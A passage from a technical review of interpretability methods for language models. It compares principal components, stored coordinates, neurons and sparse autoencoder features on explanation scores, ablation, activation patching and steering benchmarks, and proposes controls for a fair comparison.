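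Kearney found that input vectors did best on the vast majority of concepts and that value vectors usually came second. Principal components and raw coordinates were nearly tied in these three columns. The singular vectors of a weight matrix never beat the individual neurons stored in the same matrix. For repeated tokens, singular vectors of $W_{\text{out}}$ scored 25 points lower than value vectors. Millidge and Black's study did not compare singular vectors with neurons, although Kearney's comparison concerns concepts in the hidden state and not the readability of token lists.

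The comparison favours neurons because there are four times as many neurons as coordinates or singular vectors, and the best of a larger set tends to score higher. The effect is probably small. If all the directions were random, having four times as many would raise the best cosine with a concept's direction by about a tenth, which would raise an accuracy of 0.62 to roughly 0.63. This can't explain a score of 0.94, but it could explain part of the gap for the third-to-last token.

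Kearney takes the results as support for the theory that neurons have a privileged basis. A more specific reason why input vectors do well may be that training can shape them to respond to a concept while ignoring everything else that varies in the hidden state, as a good detector must. A principal component points where the hidden states vary most, so it is poorly suited to ignoring other variation. This explanation also fits another of Kearney's results. When Kearney measured only the vector that the layer-5 attention block adds, without the rest of the stream, the best coordinate and the best singular vector of those outputs both identified repeated tokens with an accuracy of 0.74, up from 0.62.

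It is unclear which model the tables describe. The text names GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, but the tables list 12, the number in GPT-2 small.

### Larger models and a better rotation

Recent studies of larger models mostly compare SAEs with each other and leave out PCA and stored coordinates. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) includes PCA in a comparison on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, but its main subject is ICA, which adds a step after PCA. Once the data are whitened, every direction has the same variance, so variance can't be used to choose a rotation. ICA instead chooses the rotation whose axes give scores that look least like a normal distribution.

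Such directions are worth looking for because a direction that picks out a single sparse feature is near zero on most tokens and large on a few. If a direction mixes many sparse features, its scores will be close to normal, because sums of many independent quantities usually are. The learned features in the 2023 comparison fit this idea weakly. Their explanation scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the skew (asymmetry) of their activations and 0.02 with the variance.

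Liu and Han report that ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with public SAEs in sparse probing, which tests how well a few directions predict a labelled concept. Sparse probing is closer to Kearney's test than to an explanation score. Liu and Han also labelled ICA components by hand and found many readable.

They argue that the 2023 comparison underrated ICA because it used a standard implementation that often fails on hidden states. On a million hidden states from GPT-2 Small, ICA converged in 2 of 12 layers with the standard settings. Scaling each hidden state to unit length and allowing a few components not to converge raised this to 10 layers. If they are right, PCA's poor results come partly from its choice of rotation, and an orthogonal rotation of whitened data can do considerably better without a large dictionary.

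### High scores without training

An explanation score ought to be lower for a model that has learned nothing than for a trained one. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features per SAE by fuzzing. The curves for trained and random weights overlapped at the largest model size, but the trained model did better at the smallest.

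As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so a token no longer had the same embedding each time it occurred. The scores fell to near chance. A transformer with random weights still has consistent embeddings, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to a token such as "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" explains that direction very well.

Features in trained and random models do respond to different things. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, while features in random models generally stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high score can therefore be accurate and still reveal nothing about what the model learned. Principal components and coordinates need the same check, since they too can respond to particular tokens in an untrained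 model.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In one variant, every decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, this variant's features had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. The score is the judge's accuracy on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 other texts, so guessing gives 0.50.

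This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to the starting one. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given direction, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. More importantly, this variant trains the encoder without this constraint, and the explanation score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines.

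For explanation scores, the more relevant variant fixes the encoder at random directions and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, which is close to what a random-rotation control with thresholds would measure. Quite a few arbitrary directions are therefore fairly easy to explain, so a basis in which a third of the axes score above 0.7 may be no better than chance.

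Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse probing. In one layer of Gemma, the best single feature reached an average accuracy of 0.72 with a trained SAE and 0.69 with frozen random decoder directions. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons, although Korznikov and colleagues describe the random baselines as matching them. They argue that the size of the dictionary inflates the scores, because some of the 73,728 features will track any given concept by chance.

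Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to count how many true features an SAE recovers. They hid 3,200 sparse features in 100 dimensions and made some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth 43%, mostly the frequent ones. PCA has a similar weakness with rare features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

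### Answering without reading the explanation

How a pipeline prepares its texts can also reveal the right answers. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their explanations. The activating examples were 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak was the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without looking at the text or the explanation, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as judges.

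Neuronpedia does not store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from its code. If the marks in the non-activating examples were instead placed uniformly at random, the rule would score 0.880. Another rule, which only counts the marks and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

The judges may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely gave the same answer as the middle-token rule in the few examples where it was wrong. The noise control of Heap and colleagues also suggests this. If their tests contained similar cues, a judge that relied on the marks alone should have scored well on the noise control too. Still, an accuracy of 0.84 doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

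To measure that contribution directly, Chen cut windows at random offsets and gave the judge either the real explanation or one from another feature. Over 49 features, one commercial model scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. So automatic scores can measure explanation quality when the texts contain no easy cues.

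### A fair comparison

A fair test of principal components against raw coordinates would combine these controls:

1. **Use the same hidden states for every basis.** Take them from one layer, leave out the first position of each text and subtract the mean. Fit PCA on one set of documents and score the axes on another.
2. **Score equal numbers of directions at matched ranks.** Order the axes of each basis by variance and sample the same ranks from each, for example 100 axes from ranks 1 to 100, 100 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and 100 from the rest. Report each group separately, so that a few good leading components can't stand in for the whole basis.
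3. **Treat signs and thresholds alike.** The two ends of an axis may need different explanations, so score both, each time keeping, say, the top 1% of activations and setting the rest to zero.
4. **Include random rotations.** Rotate the whole space to test the stored coordinates. To test the leading components, also rotate only within the space they span.
5. **Repeat everything on an untrained model.** Use the same architecture with random weights, and refit PCA to its hidden states.
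6. **Report scores within and between texts.** Give $r_w$, $r_b$ and $B$ as well as the overall correlation. A coordinate that tracks the type of passage may be worth knowing about, but it is a different finding from one that tracks individual tokens.
7. **Check what the explanation adds.** Score shuffled explanations on the same texts, along with the best rule that ignores the explanation.

The sample size limits how small a difference such a test can detect. With a standard deviation of 0.28, a study needs about 500 axes per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two bases. Groups of 100 are enough only for differences of about 0.11 or more.

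Randomly rotating the first 30 components within the space they span helps to interpret the early result about them. If the resulting 30 orthogonal directions score just as well, PCA has found a part of the space that is easy to explain, but the individual components are not special. If the original components score higher, and the advantage persists within texts and is absent in the untrained model, it makes sense to label them one by one.

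## Testing by intervention whether the model uses an axis

An axis can have an accurate explanation but no influence on the output. For instance, an axis may track plural nouns but have little effect on the later layers. To test whether the model uses an axis, one changes the hidden state along it during a forward pass and measures how the prediction changes.

### Ablating, swapping and steering

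Let $v$ be a unit vector, such as a stored axis or a principal component, so that $x\cdot v$ is the value of the hidden state $x$ along it. Mean ablation replaces this value with its average $\bar c$ over a set of inputs:

$$x\leftarrow x+(\bar c-x\cdot v)\,v.$$

If mean ablation hardly changes the predictions, the model doesn't need the variation along $v$ for those inputs. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, which also removes anything that all the inputs share. The difference is large for an outlier coordinate, such as the last coordinate in the running example, which mean ablation typically moves by about 10. Zero ablation moves it by about 50, so normalisation no longer shrinks the other coordinates. Pythia-12B lost accuracy when researchers zeroed its outlier coordinates, but part of the loss may have come from removing a constant rather than information about the text.

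A swap (also called activation patching or an interchange intervention) uses two inputs, a base input and a counterfactual one. With hidden states $x_b$ and $x_c$, it gives the base the counterfactual's value:

$$x_b\leftarrow x_b+\big((x_c-x_b)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

One can swap several orthogonal directions at once by adding $(x_c-x_b)VV^\top$ to $x_b$, where the columns of $V$ are those directions. If $V$ contains all $d$ directions, then $VV^\top=I$ and the swap replaces the whole vector, so the choice of axes matters only when one swaps some of them. The swapped values come from a real hidden state, but their combination with the rest of the vector may never occur in practice.

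Steering adds a fixed vector, $x\leftarrow x+\alpha v$, where the experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$. For a neuron, the experimenter can instead multiply the activation by a constant. As with edits along singular vectors, success shows only that the direction can influence the output, and $\alpha$ may be far outside the usual range.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a set of units, such as neurons or coordinates, that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. To test it, one chooses a measure $m$ of the behaviour, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and averages it over many inputs. Let $m(M)$ be the result for the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ the result after ablating every unit, $m(C)$ the result after ablating everything outside the circuit, and $m(\overline C)$ the result after ablating the circuit itself. Then

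$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 logits, and ablating everything reduces this to 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If ablating the circuit leaves 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

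Redundancy is the reason to report both faithfulness and completeness. If either of two neurons can produce all 4 logits on its own, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron still produces the 4 logits when we ablate the first.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out units that favour the wrong answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and the best method for one GPT-2 task reached 2.30. *MIB* therefore also reports the average distance from 1, which better suits someone who wants to explain everything the model does, not just what helps it answer correctly.

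### One feed-forward layer, before and after its output matrix

The clearest result about axes in a feed-forward layer is in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". Each such input is paired with one that has a singular subject, where the model should choose "has". The four sentence templates include relative clauses, such as "The athlete that the managers like". For each template, the team used 300 pairs to find circuits and 40 others to test them.

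Ablating every possible set of units is infeasible, so they first gave each unit an attribution score, which estimates its effect on the logit difference. The standard method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value from the counterfactual input to the original one in ten steps, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies that average by the total change in the unit's value. The circuit consists of the $k$ units with the highest scores, and every other unit is set to its mean value. The same unit at two token positions counts as two units.

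Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, at similar faithfulness and completeness. The output is $nW_{\text{out}}$, where $n$ is the vector of activations, so both kinds of circuit describe the same layer on the same inputs, one matrix multiplication apart. The standard basis gave much smaller circuits before this multiplication than after it, even though the output has fewer coordinates to choose from (4,096 per layer, compared with 14,336 neurons).

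A neuron's value vector generally has non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output, so an average coordinate carries only 1/4,096 of the neuron's direct effect. Preserving one neuron's contribution therefore takes many coordinates. A statement such as "the standard basis is good for feed-forward layers" is incomplete without specifying which vector is meant. Earlier circuit studies used the MLP output as their neuron baseline when they tested SAEs, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

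With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the attribution method, which shows that a poor search for units can make a basis look worse than it is. Their method, RelP, holds the attention weights, the normalisation factor and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed at their values for the current input. It also halves the gradient where a gated MLP multiplies two numbers, since otherwise it would count the product twice. A single backward pass then gives all the scores. The fixed values are used only to select units, and the tests run on the original model. With RelP, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons per token achieved almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

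In the residual stream, RelP improved the faithfulness of circuits made of stored coordinates, but not of circuits made of SAE features. Circuits of stored coordinates still had to be larger than circuits of neurons. Neurons also kept their advantage when the team selected units from single sentences without counterfactual partners, and when it used zero ablation. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and the results for Gemma-2-9B were similar.

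This is good evidence for reading single value vectors, since keeping a neuron means keeping a multiple of one fixed value vector. It doesn't show how value vectors rank against singular vectors or principal components, because the comparison covers only stored axes and SAEs. Mean-ablating a neuron also differs from mean-ablating the direction of its value vector in the layer's output, because many other neurons contribute to that direction.

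### Why the neuron circuits are small

An appendix to the paper compares attribution scores across the bases. Neurons' scores have more extreme values at both ends. Since the method keeps the highest-scoring components, it needs fewer neurons to reach the same total. The highest-scoring neurons come from all depths of the network. The highest-scoring coordinates of MLP outputs come mostly from the last two layers, and those of the residual stream tend to come from later layers.

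These statistics describe the advantage more than they explain it, because finding a few very high scores is nearly the same as finding a small circuit. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the advantage comes from the nonlinearity, which gives neurons a privileged basis. One could test this with a control that randomly rotates the activations after the nonlinearity, selects and ablates units along the rotated axes, and rotates back before $W_{\text{out}}$. If the hypothesis is right, the circuits should become much larger.

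The neurons in the circuits also make sense for the task. In a 500-unit circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, the units at the subject and the following preposition were generally in middle layers and encoded whether the noun was plural. The units at the last word before the verb were in very late layers and encoded the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages. Automatic descriptions missed some of this. The description of a neuron in layer 19 mentioned the token "podem", but its strongest negative activations were on plural subjects in English. (Neurons in gated MLPs can be negative.)

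Arora and colleagues then steered neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires first identifying Texas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. They also tested one neuron on 50 such questions. Multiplying its activation by a constant between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

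A circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. For the agreement task, it took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. The agreement sentences are also very regular, and mean ablation preserves whatever the averaged inputs have in common. The 200 neurons account for the choice between two verb forms in four templates, a small part of the model's grammatical ability.

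### Steering with a single principal component

Principal components appear in two large benchmarks. One of them, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a single direction can detect a concept and steer a model towards it. It uses two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which express it, and about 72 test texts, including some that use related words in a different sense.

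The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. To test steering, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any rating is low. Wu and colleagues chose the best multiple on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

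| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

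PCA here means the first principal component of the hidden states from the positive texts. At detection, it did better than chance but beat only two other methods, both gradient-based. At steering, it beat only the linear probe and a directly trained steering vector. The difference in means, which is the average hidden state of the positive texts minus that of the negative texts, is just as easy to compute and did far better on both tests.

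This is probably because hidden states vary more along other directions than along the concept's. Suppose the concept shifts hidden states by 2 along a direction $a$, on top of ordinary variation with variance 1, while the topic of the text produces a variance of 5 along another direction. If we run PCA on positive texts only, every hidden state carries the shift, so centring removes it and the variance along $a$ is 1. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the variance along $a$ rises to 2, still below 5. The first principal component follows the topic in both cases, while the difference in means points along $a$. This fits Wu and colleagues' observation that PCA on all the texts did no better than PCA on the positive ones. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, which is a further handicap unless one uses labelled examples to fix it.

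The table also shows that a direction can be excellent for reading a concept from the hidden state and still have little effect on what the model writes, so good detection is weak evidence of use. The linear probe is among the best detectors but nearly the worst steering method. Using the training texts to choose an SAE feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

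The SAE scores depend partly on the quality of the automatic labels that supplied the concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes their verdict, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Neither point strengthens the case for PCA, but AxBench has no raw-coordinate baseline, so it can't show whether one principal component is better than one raw coordinate.

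### Swapping a selected set of axes

MIB compares principal components with stored coordinates. It starts with a hypothesis about how a model solves a task. For a multiple-choice question, Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. To separate these two variables, they pair a question whose answer is D, in fourth place, with one whose choices are lettered E, Z, F and L and whose answer is F, in third place. Swapping only the second question's answer position into the first should make the model answer C, the first question's third letter, while swapping in only the answer letter should make it answer F.

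For stored coordinates, principal components and SAE features, a mask trained on the expected answers selects which axes to swap. For comparison, distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the directions themselves, and the full-vector baseline swaps the whole vector. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected output. The table averages the scores for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B over layers and over the variables of each task. ARC consists of school science questions. In RAVEL, a swap should change one attribute of a city, such as its country, and leave the others unchanged.

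| Axes | ARC (easy) | Simple multiple choice | RAVEL | Carrying in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 81.5 | 85.8 | 65.0 | 42.5 |
| Stored coordinates | 74.8 | 74.8 | 58.7 | 40.0 |
| Principal components | 74.5 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 34.5 |
| SAE features | 63.3 | 65.5 | 55.8 | 35.0 |
| Full vector | 55.3 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 32.0 |

On ARC, principal components matched stored coordinates and beat SAE features by 11 points. In the best layer for each variable, components and stored coordinates were within a point. On RAVEL, components were 5 points behind stored coordinates and 2 behind SAEs. On a GPT-2 task without SAEs, components and stored coordinates were again almost tied. The addition scores are little evidence for or against any basis, because Gemma's results were at chance and Llama's barely suggested that it has a separate variable for carrying.

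The components did badly on the simple multiple-choice questions, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that the roughly 100 available examples were too few to find good principal components. PCA on 100 hidden states can find at most 99 components. In Qwen-2.5, the smallest model tested on these questions, swapping selected components transferred the answer letter in 22% of cases, compared with 35% for swapping the full vector. If the set of components had been complete, a mask could have matched the full vector by selecting all of them, so either the set was incomplete or the mask was badly trained.

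Mueller and colleagues conclude that stored coordinates can be useful units of analysis. Their score is strong, but the stored axes don't have to be special to produce it. Suppose two variables lie along orthogonal directions $a$ and $b$ that are random relative to the axes. A mask can select every coordinate $i$ with $|a_i|>|b_i|$, which is about half of them. Swapping the selected coordinates transfers a share $\sum_i a_i^2$ of the first variable, summed over those coordinates. In high dimensions this share is $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi$, or about 82%, while only about 18% of the second variable is transferred. A trained mask can therefore separate two variables quite well even on arbitrary axes. A random-rotation control would show how much of the stored coordinates' score comes from this effect.

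DAS did best in most settings, as expected, since it fits its directions to the answers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, had also found that learned directions did at least as well as the best alignment to individual units in both of its tasks. Newer methods have improved on PCA without using the answers this way. According to *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a decomposition based on the local geometry of hidden states consistently beat PCA and SAEs on two of MIB's tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from methods that use nonlinear functions, so a single set of straight axes may be unsuitable for some variables.

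### Why the benchmarks disagree about PCA

PCA lost to SAEs on both AxBench tests but clearly beat them on MIB's ARC task. The two benchmarks use PCA very differently. AxBench takes only the direction with the most variance, while MIB takes a set of directions and uses labelled examples to determine which ones to swap, so low variance doesn't count against a component in the set. The SAE results in AxBench show how much selection with labelled examples can matter, at least for detection.

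The training data also differ. Multiple-choice prompts with a fixed format vary in only a few ways, so the position of the answer may well account for much of the variance. AxBench's texts cover many subjects and differ in many ways besides the concept.

A swap transfers values that the model produced, usually at one token, and checks for one expected answer. Steering adds the same vector throughout an open-ended response, and its score also falls if the response becomes less fluent. Principal components can be good axes for swaps even if the leading one is a poor steering vector. The results support using PCA to divide up a hidden state and another method to pick the components. They also give reason not to treat the first component as the direction of a concept.

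### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a successful swap doesn't necessarily show that the model stores the variable along the swapped direction. The swap may activate a dormant pathway, one that can affect the output but normally doesn't.

Two dimensions are enough to see how. Let the hidden state be $x=sa$, where $s$ is $+1$ for plural subjects and $-1$ for singular ones. The later layers ignore $a$. They do read an orthogonal direction $b$, but the value along $b$ is 0 for every input. Now swap along the mixture $v=(a+b)/\sqrt2$, with a singular base and a plural counterfactual:

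$$-a+\big(2a\cdot v\big)\,v=-a+\sqrt2\,v=-a+(a+b)=b.$$

The value along $b$ is now 1, which never happens on real text. The later layers respond to it, and the output changes as if the subject had become plural. Yet the model doesn't use the information along $a$, and the direction it does use, $b$, carries no information. Mean ablation along $v$ has the same problem because it leaves a value of $-s/2$ along $b$.

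MLP activations have many dimensions in which this can happen. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per MLP layer and a residual stream of width 4,096, so at least 10,240 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the layer's output. A pattern in those dimensions can track a feature perfectly without contributing to the output. Methods that train a direction to change the output, such as DAS, may be especially likely to find mixtures like $v$, because such mixtures satisfy the training objective.

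Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that the term covers explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The definition is hard to get right. Suppose two neurons have the same value vector, and one has activation $s$ and the other $-s$. Their contributions always cancel, so the layer writes nothing. If we swap only the first neuron's activation, the layer writes twice the value vector or its negative. The geometry is the same as before, with $a$ along the difference of the two neurons and $b$ along their sum. But one could equally say that the first neuron writes the feature and the second erases it. Whether the swap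 is misleading depends on whether the claim is about the neuron or the layer. This problem can arise even when we intervene on stored axes.

Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace swaps altogether, but they call for additional evidence. The two-dimensional example suggests some checks:

- Swap the whole vector as well. In the example this replaces $-a$ with $a$ and has no effect, so an effect from swapping only $v$ is suspicious. A full swap can also fail for a harmless reason, namely that it transfers several variables at once.
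- Split the direction into the part that the next matrix reads and the part that it ignores, and swap along each part alone. If neither works, the effect of the combined direction depends on the mixture.
- Compare the values after the swap with those on ordinary text. A value of 1 along a direction that is otherwise always 0 reveals the problem immediately.

PCA avoids the simplest version of this problem. If the value along $b$ is constant over the data, its covariance with every other direction is zero. Then $b$ is a component with zero variance, and all the components with positive variance are orthogonal to it, so a swap along them doesn't change the value along $b$. In the example, PCA returns $a$, and swapping along $a$ correctly shows that the model doesn't use $a$. This holds only for directions that are exactly constant on the data used to fit the components. If $b$ varies slightly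 along with $a$, the first component tilts towards $b$, and a large swap can push the value along $b$ beyond its normal range.
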